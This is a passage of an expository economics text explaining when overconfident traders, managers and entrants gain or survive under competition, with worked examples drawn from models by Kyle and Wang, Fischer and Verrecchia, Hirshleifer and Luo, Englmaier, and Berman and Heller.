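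Fehr and Fischbacher dispute this reading. They argue that people's choices are predictable because many are conditional cooperators, but they report that selfish participants earned more than conditional cooperators. Their evidence therefore points to selection against the cooperators. Better-than-chance prediction shows that cooperative dispositions are partly visible, but as the calculation above shows, they may still not be visible enough to give cooperators the advantage that Frank's theory requires.

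Frank's *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005) responded in the same journal issue. Frank had earlier proposed an "adaptive standard of rationality", under which economists may add tastes to the narrow model of self-interest only if they can plausibly show that these tastes do not hamper people in acquiring resources under competition. By this standard, comparing earnings is a fair test of his theory. A later defence, *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (2021), separates Frank's account of the emotions and visible markers behind behaviour from his evolutionary model of behaviour and its effects on fitness. Fehr and Fischbacher's finding bears most directly on the evolutionary model.

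This finding is limited to earnings in a laboratory. In Frank's model, cooperators gain by seeking one another out, and an experiment that assigned partners would leave out that advantage. People outside the laboratory can also ask around, watch someone for years and end a relationship that goes badly, which should make detection more accurate than it is after a short conversation. But they can also meet impostors who have practised for years and be fooled by them.

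## Overconfident traders in financial markets

In several models from the late 1990s onward, overconfident traders survive alongside accurate ones and even replace them. Economists have long objected to theories that rely on irrational investors because traders who misjudge a share tend to lose money to those who judge it better, so competition should remove biased agents from financial markets if it does so anywhere. In some of the models, overconfident traders gain because their rivals give way. In others, they gain by taking risks that more accurate traders would avoid, even though rivals do not react to them.

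Overconfidence here has the narrow meaning given by Gervais (2019) in *Behavioral Issues*. A trader receives a signal that equals the truth plus random noise, and an overconfident trader underestimates the variance of the noise. He buys too much on good news and sells too much on bad news, so he is not necessarily an optimist.

### How orders move the price

Most of the commitment models start from a market that Albert Kyle described in 1985, which Fischer and Verrecchia (1999) explain clearly in *Public Information and Heuristic Trade*. A share will pay an uncertain amount. Informed traders have private news about that amount, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. Everyone sends orders to a market maker, who sees only the total. In the basic version, the market maker sets the price equal to the share's expected value given that total. A large net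 purchase may mean that someone has good news, so it raises the price. Informed traders know their own orders will move the price against them, so they limit the size of their orders.

Suppose two traders receive the same signal, and it implies that a share is worth $3 more than the public thinks. Every thousand shares of net buying raises the price by $1, and noise trades cancel out on average. If both traders read the signal correctly, they buy 1,000 shares each. The price rises by $2, and each trader makes $1 a share, or $1,000.

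Suppose one trader overrates the signal and thinks the share is worth an extra $3.75, and the other trader knows this. The overconfident trader buys 1,500 shares, and the accurate one cuts back to 750 because the overconfident trader's buying raises the price. The price rises by $2.25. The overconfident trader makes 75 cents a share, or $1,125, and the accurate trader makes $562.50. The traders' orders play the same role here as the firms' output in the Cournot duopoly.

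### The speculators' duopoly

In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, Kyle and Wang (1997) modeled two informed speculators and concluded that an overconfident trader may earn more than his rational opponent and more than he would earn if he were rational himself. They attribute this to overconfidence acting like a commitment device in a standard Cournot duopoly. "Agreement to disagree" means that each trader knows how the other interprets the information but keeps his own interpretation.

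A simplified version with one shared signal shows how large the effect can be. Let m be the correct estimate, given the signal, of how far the share's value differs from what the public expects. Trader 1 believes that the difference is k₁m and trader 2 believes that it is k₂m, so k = 1 describes an accurate trader. If each unit of net buying raises the price by λ, trader 1 chooses an order x₁ to maximize

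(k₁m − λ(x₁ + x₂))x₁,

and trader 2 does the same with k₂. Solving the two conditions together gives

x₁ = (2k₁ − k₂)m/(3λ).

The two orders together move the price by a fraction S = (k₁ + k₂)/3 of the correct estimate. The market maker knows k₁ and k₂ and chooses λ so that the price is the best estimate of value given total orders. If we measure m and the noise traders' orders in units of their standard deviations, this requires

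λ = √(S(1 − S)).

Trader 1's average profit, calculated with the correct estimate rather than his own, is then

((2k₁ − k₂)/3) × √(3/(k₁ + k₂) − 1).

| Weights k₁ and k₂ | Trader 1 earns | Trader 2 earns | Noise traders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.471 |
| 1.25 and 1 | 0.289 | 0.144 | 0.433 |
| 1.43 and 1 | 0.300 | 0.093 | 0.393 |
| 1.25 and 1.25 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.373 |
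| 1.31 and 1.31 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.331 |

A trader with a weight of 1.25 raises his profit by more than a fifth, from 0.236 to 0.289. About half of this gain comes from his rival's smaller order, which by itself would raise his profit to 0.265. The rest comes from the market maker, who knows that one trader overreacts, so he treats a given amount of buying as weaker evidence of good news and moves the price less. The best weight against an accurate rival is about 1.43. If both traders can be biased, each does best with a weight of 1.31 when the other also has a weight of 1.31, and both then earn less than two accurate traders would.

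Suppose instead that the bias is hidden, so that the rival and the market maker both behave as if trader 1 were accurate. At 1.25 he now earns 0.203, less than the 0.236 he would have earned if accurate. But his rival earns only 0.147, because the extra trading has worsened the price for both of them. The overconfident trader therefore earns more than his rival even though his bias has lowered his own profit. Kyle and Wang compare an overconfident trader's profit both with his rival's and with what he would have earned with correct beliefs. Only the second comparison can show that the bias itself is profitable, since earning more than the rival shows an advantage only within that pair, as with the secretly biased duopolist.

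### Two funds choose their managers

Kyle and Wang then let two investment funds choose what kind of manager to hire. They found that, for some parameter values, the hiring game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both funds hire overconfident managers.

The table above gives the payoffs when each fund can hire either an accurate manager or an overconfident one with a weight of 1.25. If the other fund's manager is accurate, a fund earns 0.289 with an overconfident manager and 0.236 with an accurate one. If the other fund's manager is overconfident, it earns 0.186 and 0.144 respectively. Each fund therefore does better by hiring the overconfident manager, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both hired accurate ones. As with the firm that hires a size-loving manager, the owners don't need to be biased themselves.

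The qualification about parameter values matters partly because k has an upper limit in the simplified version, where a trader can at most believe that his signal is perfect. The more precise the signal, the lower this limit. If the noise in the signal has a quarter of the variance of the share's value, the correct response is to move one's estimate by 80 cents for each dollar in the signal. A trader who thinks the signal is perfect moves his estimate by a full dollar, so k cannot exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. For k to reach 1.31, the noise must have at least 31 per cent of the variance of the share's value.

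Overconfident managers do not take over the population if they are too overconfident. Suppose the only ones available have a weight of 1.48. One of them earns 0.299 against an accurate manager, but two facing each other earn just 0.057 each. An accurate manager facing an overconfident one earns 0.079, so a fund whose rival has already hired an overconfident manager does better to hire an accurate one. In a large population of funds that meet in random pairs, selection would lead to a mixture with about 74 per cent overconfident managers, whereas managers with a weight of 1.25 would take over completely. When the two managers' weights add up to 3 or more, the informed orders would push the price to the correct estimate or past it, and the market maker has no price rule of this kind that breaks even.

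Wang himself extended the duopoly to a dynamic setting, first in a 1997 working paper and later in work published in 2001. According to Hirshleifer and Luo (2000), in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, this extension shows that overconfident traders can survive in the long run. Survival is a weaker claim than the takeover in the example with 1.25, and the example with 1.48 shows how survival can occur without takeover.

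### Who loses

All the informed traders' profits in Kyle's market come from the noise traders. Two accurate speculators take 0.471 from them on average, while two overconfident speculators at 1.31 take 0.331. Competition between overconfident funds therefore makes it cheaper for people who just need cash to sell their shares. Gervais summarises a 1998 study in which Terrance Odean added overconfidence to three market models. In all three, overconfidence raised trading volume and market depth (a given order moved the price less) and lowered welfare. Its effects on volatility and on how much information prices contain depended on the model.

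*Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Yajun Wang, 2018) models a market with no noise traders to profit from, only informed traders who each think their own signal is more precise than the others think it is. One trader's gain is another's loss, so by symmetry their true average profit from trading is zero, though each expects to gain. In the one-period version, they trade only if each believes his own signal is more than 2 + 2/(N − 2) times as accurate as another trader's, where N is the number of traders and accuracy is the square root of precision. The ratio must exceed 4 with three traders and 2.2 with twelve. Overconfidence sustains trading in this market, but the model's symmetry rules out any advantage for overconfident traders over accurate ones.

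### Whether rivals know the bias, and share the news

The duopoly result depends on the rival knowing that the trader is overconfident. This premise combines private confidence, which is a speculator's confidence in himself, with public confidence, which is the confidence that speculators attribute to their competitors. Caballe and Sákovics separate the two in *Speculating against an overconfident market*.

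In the duopoly, a trader profits from being thought overconfident but loses some of that profit if he really is. An accurate trader whom everyone believes to have a confidence level of 1.25 earns 0.325, while a trader who really has that level earns 0.289, so mimics have an advantage here too. If orders are anonymous, even a truly overconfident trader may have trouble becoming known as one, because rivals would have to infer his bias from past prices, which also reflect noise trades.

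The rival must also have much the same information. In a 1998 paper on the survival of aggressive traders, Benos considered signals that are only imperfectly correlated, and he too found that overconfident traders may earn more than they would by becoming rational. Hirshleifer and Luo quote his explanation that the result comes from a first-mover advantage, like that of a Stackelberg leader, and "not from excessive risk-taking".

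The advantage disappears if the traders know about entirely different things. *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity* (2019) extends the Kyle and Wang framework to two groups of traders whose signals concern independent parts of an asset's value. Suppose one trader knows about a company's sales and another about its lawsuits, and the two kinds of news are unrelated and equally important. If both traders are accurate, each earns about 0.354, in the same units as before. If the first trader visibly overweights his news by a quarter, his profit falls to 0.337 and the other's rises to 0.359.

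The lawyer has no reason to cut back, because on average the sales expert's orders do not push the price in the direction of her own news. They only make the market maker adjust the price less in response to orders, so she trades more. Even a very small bias does not help the sales expert, because he loses more by overtrading than he gains from the less responsive price. Commitment is therefore most profitable when several funds have bought the same research or follow the same company, rather than when one fund knows something that nobody else does.

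### How many informed traders there are

Fischer and Verrecchia extend the duopoly to any number of informed traders who all receive the same private signal. Some of these traders, called heuristic traders, overreact to the signal by a fixed factor because they are overconfident or neglect background information. The public also receives a noisy version of the signal, and the market maker charges for the cost of holding shares. Over time, the population shifts towards whichever type of trader earns more.

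When there are only a few informed traders, only the overconfident ones survive. As their number increases, others survive too, and the overconfident share shrinks towards zero as the number of traders grows without limit. Fischer and Verrecchia attribute this to the shift from oligopoly to perfect competition. An aggressive trader gains by crowding out other traders' orders, which no single trader can do in a large enough market.

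Their formulas give a simple limit when the public information is worthless. If N traders share the signal and n of them have a weight of r while the rest are accurate, the average gain on a share that an informed trader buys on good news is proportional to

(1 − n(r − 1))/(N + 1).

As long as the gain per share is positive, overconfident traders earn more than accurate ones because they buy more shares. The gain falls to zero when the number of overconfident traders, n, reaches 1/(r − 1). With a weight of r = 1.25, n is four, which is 40 per cent of the informed traders in a market with ten and 0.4 per cent in a market with a thousand. Even in the larger market, accurate traders would also earn nothing on average from their news, because four overconfident traders are enough to move the price to its correct level.

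Overconfident traders make bad deals when their combined buying pushes a stock's price above its value and an accurate trader sells to them. Better public information lowers the proportion of overconfident traders further, since it leaves less private information to profit from. Fischer and Verrecchia therefore expect more overreaction in the stocks of companies that disclose little, but they are reluctant to propose a measure of overconfident trading to test this directly.

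### Traders too small to influence anyone

Commitment cannot explain how an overconfident trader survives among thousands of others. Hirshleifer and Luo offer a different explanation. In their model, informed traders are risk-averse, all see the same signal, and are each so small that they take the price as given.

Unlike De Long and colleagues, Hirshleifer and Luo let prices respond to everyone's combined trades. They also assume the asset is in zero net supply, meaning that for every share someone holds, someone else owes one. Traders therefore cannot gain simply by holding more of the market, as they could in the older model.

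Let θ be the asset's payoff, with mean μ and variance σ_θ². Let s = θ + ε be the signal, where the error ε has a true variance of σ_ε², and let p be the price. A trader with risk aversion a who believes that the error variance is σ² will hold

(1/a)[(s − p)/σ² + (μ − p)/σ_θ²]

units of the asset. An accurate trader uses σ_ε² for σ², and an overconfident one uses some smaller value σ_c². The two differ only in how strongly they respond to s − p, the gap between signal and price. An overconfident trader therefore earns more than an accurate one whenever the average of

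(s − p)(θ − p)

is positive. In words, he earns more if the signal tends to lie above the price when the asset is underpriced, and below it when the asset is overpriced.

Noise traders help to make this so. When they buy for reasons unrelated to value, they push the price above both the signal and the likely payoff, and whoever bets most heavily on the signal gains most. The informed traders' own enthusiasm works the other way. When they put a lot of weight on the signal, its errors get into the price, and a trader who follows the signal then buys at prices that are too high. Once we solve for the price at which purchases equal sales, the average above turns out to be proportional to

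1 + a²σ_x²σ_θ² − Qσ_ε²,

where σ_x² is the variance of noise trading and Q is the average precision that informed traders attribute to the signal. (Precision is one divided by the error variance.) The two types earn the same when this expression is zero. Since Q depends on how many traders are overconfident, we can solve for their long-run share, which is

a²σ_x²σ_θ²σ_c²/(σ_ε² − σ_c²).

The share of accurate traders is 1 minus this amount. If the formula gives 1 or more, no accurate traders remain.

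Suppose that a and all the true variances equal 1. Overconfident and accurate traders then earn the same only when informed traders, on average, treat the signal as twice as precise as it is. Overconfident traders who perceive an error variance of 0.25 treat it as four times as precise as it is, while accurate traders perceive its true precision. The average is therefore two when a third of the traders are overconfident, which is their share in the long run. If overconfident traders instead perceive an error variance of 0.5, they treat the signal as exactly twice as precise as it is, so the average reaches two only when everyone is overconfident, and accurate traders disappear. Accurate traders also disappear when the bias is milder than this, because overconfident traders earn more than an accurate trader would even when they make up the whole market.

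Mild overconfidence does better than extreme overconfidence. Overconfident traders keep a positive share in this model unless there are no noise traders or they think the signal is perfect.

This advantage does not come from commitment, because nobody changes an order in response to a particular trader's disposition. It is therefore the same whether his bias is visible or hidden. It also exists when only a tiny part of the market is informed, whereas the commitment effect matters only when informed traders are numerous or large enough to move prices.

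The overconfident trader gains because his bias offsets his own caution, as with the risk-averse investor at the start. An accurate trader with half the risk aversion of the others would do better. In the example where a third of the traders are overconfident, both types earn about 0.33 on average. The less risk-averse accurate trader would hold positions twice as large as those of the other accurate traders and earn about 0.67. Friedman's argument would hold in this model if some accurate traders were risk-neutral, but it would still fail in the duopoly.

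The two kinds of model also make opposite predictions about how noise trading affects the share of overconfident traders. In Hirshleifer and Luo's model, more noise trading leaves more mispricing to exploit, so the overconfident share rises. In Fischer and Verrecchia's, it makes the price less sensitive to informed orders. Rivals then cut their orders by less in response to an aggressive trader, and the overconfident share falls. A good measure of overconfidence across markets could help show which effect is more important.

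### Profit, utility and growth

The advantage of commitment in the duopoly depends little on whether selection is based on profit or utility. Kyle and Wang report that the overconfident trader can have both higher expected profit and higher expected utility. Fischer and Verrecchia's traders are risk-neutral, so the two measures are equivalent for them.

Hirshleifer and Luo's result does depend on it. In the earlier case where a and the true variances are 1 and every informed trader is accurate, each earns 0.5 on average. A newcomer who perceives an error variance of 0.25 earns 1.25 on average, but the variance of his profit is more than ten times theirs. The traders in this model judge a position by its expected profit minus half the variance of that profit. Calculated with the correct probabilities, this measure averages 0.25 for the accurate traders and about −1.44 for the newcomer. Someone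 who understood both records would not want to copy him.

Hirshleifer and Luo assume that people copy the overconfident trader despite the risk he takes, because a single observation shows more about a trader's profit than about his risk. This is plausible for imitators who see last year's results and little else. They also suggest that their dynamics could arise if traders met at random and sometimes switched to the other type when it had made more money. But all traders of one type see the same signal and hold the same position, so in any one period they all win or lose together. Their average profit equals the expected profit only over many periods, and one bad draw could set back the whole overconfident population.

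Selection may also work through accumulated wealth, in which case average profit can be a poor guide. Suppose an asset either doubles or loses 60 per cent of its value each year, with equal probability. An investor who puts all his money into it every year gains 20 per cent a year on average, and one who always keeps half his money in cash gains 10 per cent. But one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $80 for the bold investor and into $105 for the cautious one. Over several decades the cautious investor will almost certainly be richer. The bold investor's average remains higher only because he has a small chance of making an enormous fortune.

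An overconfident trader who bets a large part of his wealth on each signal could lose out in the same way, even with the higher expected profit. Hirshleifer and Luo's traders avoid this problem because the size of their bets does not depend on their wealth and they cannot go bankrupt. Sandroni's result that accurate forecasters drive out inaccurate ones concerns traders who save and reinvest, so it does not contradict Hirshleifer and Luo's.

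### When underestimating risk does not help

A bias towards boldness does not always help a cautious trader. *On the survival of earnings fixated traders in an informational environment* (2018), another paper by Luo, gives a counterexample. The model again has a competitive market and a signal about the asset's payoff, and types spread according to profit. Traders who fixate on reported earnings underestimate both the variance and the mean of the payoff. They earn less than rational traders and disappear in the long run. Luo concludes that underestimating risk does not by itself make a trader better at exploiting the noise traders' mistakes.

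This fits Hirshleifer and Luo's earlier model better than it may seem to. They noted that their effect would hold even if overconfident traders judged risk correctly, because it comes mainly from reacting more strongly to a valid signal. Boldness is profitable if it makes a trader act on good information he would otherwise neglect out of caution, an advantage he doesn't have when he bets on a mistaken estimate.

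It also matters whether overconfidence lasts. A trader who thinks his signals are four times as precise as they are should soon find that his forecasts miss by more than he expects. Hirshleifer and Luo concede that rational learning would remove the overconfidence, but they cite psychological evidence that people credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, which can keep confidence high even in traders who lose money. Their model omits learning and holds each type's confidence fixed.

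Experimental evidence on how overconfidence affects profits is mixed. In a laboratory asset market, Wang, Friedman and Bowen (*Overconfidence and Market Performance*) found that overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits in some settings where everyone knew how precise the private signals in the market were. It lowered their profits in the more realistic setting where traders knew only the precision of their own signals.

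## Overconfident managers and entrants in product markets

A manufacturer may gain by hiring an overconfident manager, just as a fund can gain by hiring an overconfident trader. Economists first treated this as a question about pay. John Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) and, separately, Steven Sklivas (1987) asked what an owner should reward a manager for when a rival firm can see the contract. They found that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more of it by publicly rewarding the manager for something else, a practice called *strategic delegation*.

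### Paying managers for something other than profit

Suppose two firms sell at a price of 15 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If both managers receive a share of profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one owner offers her manager a share of revenue instead. He ignores production costs because they no longer affect his pay, and the rival knows this. He produces 6 units, the rival cuts back to 3, and her firm earns 18. The outcome is the same as in the Cournot duopoly when one firm visibly overestimated demand by 3.

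The other owner can do the same. If each can choose any mix of profit and revenue, both end up basing a fifth of the manager's pay on profit and the rest on revenue, and each firm earns only 11.52. *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers* (Englmaier, 2010) explains that Vickers's contracts instead reward a manager partly for outperforming the rival, which also makes him more aggressive.

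Firms that set prices need the opposite kind of contract. According to *Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020), the owners of such firms in Fershtman and Judd's model want managers to act as if costs were higher than they are. The owners therefore reward profit but penalise sales, and the managers charge more.

### Hiring a belief

A contract can be undone, like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, which the seller could pay to cancel. Once the rival has settled on producing 3 units, the owner would earn more if her manager produced 4.5 units instead of 6. She and the manager can both gain by privately replacing the public contract with an ordinary share of profit, so a rival who suspects this has no reason to cut back.

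A manager who sincerely overrates demand produces 6 units even when his pay depends only on profit. Schroeder, Tremblay and colleagues (2022) point out in *CEO confidence bias and strategic choice* that tying pay to profit need not change such a manager's behaviour. The owner could still secretly pay him to produce less on a particular occasion. If he receives a tenth of profit, he thinks that cutting output from 6 to 4.5 would lower his pay by about 0.2, while the owner would gain about 2. But the owner has to make a new deal for each decision or talk him out of his belief, whereas a single private contract would change every decision of a manager who overproduces only because of how he is paid.

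Englmaier gives more practical reasons for relying on beliefs. An owner can choose an optimistic manager even if regulation restricts unusual pay schemes or the parties cannot write an enforceable one. In his model, two firms invest in research to cut their costs and then compete on price for the same customers. The firm with the lower cost wins the whole market, and its profit margin is the difference between the two costs, so the firms gain nothing if both cut costs equally. The managers care only about the expense of the research and about winning, perhaps because winning brings promotion.

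For example, suppose that luck can move each firm's cost up or down by up to 2, that winning is worth 4 to a manager, and that cutting costs by θ requires spending θ²/2. Two realistic managers each cut costs by 1 and spend 0.5. Two managers who each imagine a head start of 2 think extra effort is less likely to decide the outcome, so each cuts costs by 0.5 and spends 0.125. Each firm still wins half the time, with the same average margin.

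Owners want the most optimistic managers when luck matters moderately. If luck can move costs by as much as 3, owners want managers who imagine a head start of 1.5. This rises to 2 when luck can move costs by 2, and falls to about 1.7 when luck can move them by only 1.2. With so little luck, a slightly larger investment is very likely to win the market, so a complacent manager is a bigger risk.

No rival in the model responds to this optimism, although Englmaier describes it as a commitment. Each manager wrongly assumes that the other agrees about who is ahead, so the other's actual optimism does not affect his own choice. The owner gains because optimism offsets the manager's excessive desire to win. If she ran the firm herself, she would also cut costs by 0.5. An optimist is a better choice here than an ambitious realist, but no better than someone who maximizes profit.

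### When firms set prices

The useful error depends on what firms compete over. Suppose that each of two firms sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and that production costs nothing. Unbiased firms charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32. If one firm overrates demand by t units and the other knows this, the first raises its price by 4t/15 and the second raises its price by a quarter as much. The biased firm earns

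32 + 4t/15 − 28t²/225,

which is highest when t is about 1.07. It then earns 32.14, while its unbiased rival earns 33.15. The rival gains more because it can charge a higher price than before and still undercut the biased firm. If the rival did not know about the bias and kept its price at 4, the biased firm would earn only 31.86.

A manager may also underestimate costs. To compare the two errors, let each unit cost 1 and let customers buy one more unit at any given prices. Unbiased firms still earn 32. A manager who thinks production is free charges too little, and the rival cuts its price in response.

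| Firm 1's manager | Margins over true cost | Firm 1 earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 and 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Overrates demand by 1.07 | 4.29 and 4.07 | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| Underestimates unit cost by 1 | 3.47 and 3.87 | 30.97 | 29.90 |
| Overrates demand by 1.09, as does the rival | 4.36 and 4.36 | 33.32 | 33.32 |

People might call either manager an optimist, but only the one who overrates demand helps the owner. Even the best visible bias adds less than half a per cent to profit here, compared with 12.5 per cent in the Cournot duopoly.

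The rule of three signs implies that slight optimism about demand raises a firm's profit, whether the firms all set outputs or all set prices. Schroeder and colleagues find the opposite when one firm sets its output and the other its price. Owners then prefer underconfident managers, who underestimate how much a higher output or price will raise profit. If the output-setting firm produces more, its rival lowers its price, which hurts the output-setting firm. If the price-setting firm charges more, its rival produces more, which hurts the price-setting firm. Both firms therefore gain by choosing a slightly lower output or price than an accurate manager would.

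Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, conclude that owners hire aggressive managers whether firms compete in prices or in quantities, unlike in the older work on contracts. Pires and Santos-Pinto (2020), in *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry*, summarise the result by saying that both firms hire managers who overestimate the size of the market, so prices and industry profit fall. That summary fits the Cournot duopoly, but in the price example above, the same optimism raises prices and both firms' profits.

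Customers are worse off in the price example because each firm charges 4.36 instead of 4. Schroeder and colleagues report that, in models with specific demand and cost functions, biased managers increase the combined gains of customers and firms under quantity competition and reduce them under price competition.

### Firms that misread their own data

A manager who overrates demand should eventually discover the mistake from sales figures, but Berman and Heller describe an error that a firm's own data may appear to confirm.

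In their example, a firm's daily sales equal 20 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price, and production costs nothing. To find out how customers respond to price, its employees offer a discount on some days. A discount of 5 brings in 5 extra sales. But the employees offer it on quiet days, when they have more time to change the price and demand is 1 below average, and charge the full price on busy days, when demand is 1 above average. The discount therefore appears to bring in only 3 extra sales. A naive analyst concludes that customers are only 60 per cent as sensitive to price as they really are, so the firm charges more.

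If both firms have accurate analysts, each earns about 277. If one firm has a naive analyst, it earns 287 and its rival earns 351. If both analysts are naive, each firm earns 375. A firm therefore does better with a naive analyst whether its rival's analyst is accurate or naive, as long as the rival has time to respond.

Better measurement would appear to help in the short run. Suppose both firms have naive analysts and charge 25. If one firm corrects its estimate and lowers its price to 20, it earns 400 until the other lowers its price too. The accurate firm's profit then falls to about 351. A firm that kept its naive analyst and repeated the discount test would get the same wrong estimate and conclude that its price was right.

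In Berman and Heller's model, each firm occasionally reviews its analyst, perhaps once a year, and is more likely to replace one whose work has led to low profit. Over time, firms settle on analysts whose errors are best replies to one another, and no one has to see the strategic value of bad analysis for this to happen. In that equilibrium, each firm charges what a patient, fully informed firm would charge if it could set its price first and knew how its biased rivals would respond.

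The same model predicts that firms will overrate the effect of advertising and spend too much on it. If each firm's advertising takes customers from the other and their advertising decisions are strategic substitutes, both firms earn less than they would if both judged its effect accurately. In *Naive analytics*, Berman and Heller (2025) develop this argument for the case where algorithms produce the estimates.

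Strategic delegation could produce the same prices, but the owners would know how customers respond and deliberately pay managers to sell less. In the naive-analytics model, pay depends on profit and the estimates of that response are wrong. Berman and Heller cite studies in which firms price as though customers were less sensitive to price than they are and advertise as though advertising worked better than it does. This evidence supports their explanation over delegation, but it does not show that firms keep the errors because they are profitable. Firms could make the same mistakes simply because good measurement is difficult.

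### Beating a rival or beating the average

The lone naive firm adds 10 to its own profit and 74 to its rival's, so anyone comparing only these two firms would conclude that the rival had the better analyst. Mark Schaffer argued more generally in 1989 that profit maximizers need not be the best survivors in small markets. A firm can pull ahead by hurting its rivals more than itself, as the vengeful player did in a small group.

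In the price example, the firm whose manager underestimates costs earns 30.97, less than the 32 it would earn with an accurate manager, but its rival earns only 29.90. If investors put their money into the more profitable of the two, the manager's firm grows at the rival's expense. A manager who overestimates demand raises his firm's profit above 32, but its rival earns more, at 33.15.

Selection across many separate markets gives a different result. Suppose the markets are identical, each has two firms, and only one firm overall has a biased manager. If he overestimates demand by 1.07, his firm earns more than the average accurate firm once there are at least five markets, because most accurate firms earn 32. If he underestimates costs by 1, his firm earns more than that average only when there is a single market.

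If selection depends only on which firm in a pair earns more, a firm with a margin of 3 is unbeatable, because it earns 2(q − 3)² more than a rival with a margin of q. But two such firms earn only 27 each, compared with 32 each for two profit maximizers.

Absolute and relative profit conflict less in the Cournot duopoly than in price competition, and a visibly optimistic manager in a Cournot duopoly does well by either measure. In price competition, the direction of the bias that selection favours depends on whether investors and imitators compare a firm with its direct competitor or with firms in other markets. Predicting which managers survive therefore requires knowing how capital moves or whom firms imitate, as well as having a model of the market.

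### Managers who aim for a target

Some managers may stop trying to increase profit once it reaches a target. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies agents who group payoffs into categories and treat all payoffs in a category as equally good.

In the Cournot duopoly, suppose both managers want a profit of 18 and do not care about earning more. If each produces 3 units, both firms earn 18 and neither manager has a reason to change. Suppose one owner then visibly replaces her manager with a profit maximizer, who would produce more. The other manager can no longer reach his target, so he raises output to earn as much as he can. Both firms end up producing 4 units and earning 16. Replacing the original manager with one who overrates demand by 3 would earn the owner 18, the same as she earned before.

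Two such managers therefore earn more than two accurate maximizers, while two optimistic ones earn less. But the same targets are compatible with each firm producing 4 and earning 16, since neither manager can then reach 18 by acting alone. Halpern and colleagues also find that the effect, as with other dispositions, disappears if each side has almost no chance of seeing how the other side groups payoffs.

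### Entering first

Overconfidence may also affect when a firm enters a market. In Pires and Santos-Pinto's model, two firms choose how much to produce, and each can commit to an output early or wait. Each firm has either a low or a high cost and does not know the other's. One firm always judges its own cost correctly, while the other, overconfident firm sometimes mistakes a high cost for a low one, but never the reverse. In the equilibrium they study, a firm commits early if it thinks its cost is low and waits if it thinks its cost is high, so the overconfident firm is more likely to commit first.

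Suppose that the price is 10 minus total output, that unit costs are 0 or 1.2 with equal probability, and that the overconfident firm mistakes a high cost for a low one a fifth of the time. It then commits early 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the accurate firm. The equilibrium formulas give average profits of about 9.70 for the overconfident firm and 8.81 for its rival, compared with about 9.36 each if both firms were accurate.

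Pires and Santos-Pinto explain the effect as a trade-off between the gain from leading and the loss from producing too much. The gain exceeds the loss if the difference in costs is small. However, the equilibrium exists only if a firm that knows its cost is high prefers to wait. A firm that mistakes its high cost for a low one and commits early therefore earns less, about 7.11 instead of 7.61 in the example. Overconfidence is still profitable on average because the accurate rival expects more early commitments and produces less. When the rival has a low cost, it commits to about 3.66 units instead of 3.90.

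This works only for mild overconfidence. If the biased firm mistakes a high cost for a low one more than about two thirds of the time, a low-cost rival does better by waiting to see what the biased firm does, and the equilibrium no longer exists. The model also has equilibria in which one firm always moves first, whatever it thinks its cost is. If both firms are overconfident, they are likely to commit early to large outputs, which lowers the price and their combined profit.

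Whalley and Zhang (2019), in *The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry*, study markets in which demand changes unpredictably. An optimist expects faster growth than a realist does. If the realist enters first, the optimist will soon follow, so the realist has the market to itself for less time. Suppose entering before demand has grown costs the realist 20, and each year without a competitor brings in an extra 5. Early entry is worthwhile if the competitor will stay out for five years, but not if it will arrive after three.

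The optimist can therefore enter first. It can also wait longer than it could against a rival more eager to enter, so demand is higher when it invests. Whalley and Zhang show that an optimistic firm may even enter before a competitor with lower costs and higher revenues, if that competitor's advantage is not too great. Like the neighbour whose temper deters a theft, the optimist gains from the threat of a response that would harm it, without having to carry it out. This works only if the realist knows about the optimism and believes it will last.

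### Too many entrants

Overconfidence can also lead people into markets where they lose money. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this in the laboratory. Participants decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. Entrants ranked within the market's capacity shared $50, with higher ranks getting more, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on skill, measured by a quiz or puzzles, in others.

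Under these rules, the entrants' combined profit falls to zero when five more people enter than the market can hold. With a capacity of four, nine entrants break even as a group, and each additional entrant lowers the total by $10. People entered more often when the ranking depended on skill. The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, and entrants in these groups lost money on average. Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake *reference group neglect*, because the volunteers seemed to forget that their competitors had also volunteered out of confidence in their own skill.

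The prizes and losses were the same in the chance and skill conditions, so it is hard to explain the extra entry by a general liking for risk. But everyone chose at once, so no participant could deter others by showing confidence, and the losses therefore do not count against models in which optimism keeps a rival out. Testing those models would require an experiment in which some participants learn how confident the others are before deciding whether to enter.

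## Overconfidence and self-deception in contests

In contests over food, jobs or status, rivals usually size each other up first, unlike in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, and overrating oneself may then help. Moore and Healy distinguish three errors that people call overconfidence: overestimating one's performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. The overconfident traders made the third error. Most of the contestants below overrate their strength or ability, in absolute terms or relative to a rival.

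### Two claimants and one resource

*The evolution of overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) presents the best-known evolutionary model of overconfidence. Two individuals come across a resource worth r, and each decides whether to claim it without knowing what the other will do. A lone claimant gets r. If both claim it, they fight and each loses c, but the stronger one takes the resource, leaving the winner with r − c and the loser with −c. If neither claims it, both get nothing.

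Each individual judges the other's strength with a random error and may also misjudge its own by a fixed bias k. It claims the resource if

own strength + k > other's strength + error.

An accurate individual has k = 0 and an overconfident one has a positive k. Nobody can see anyone else's k.

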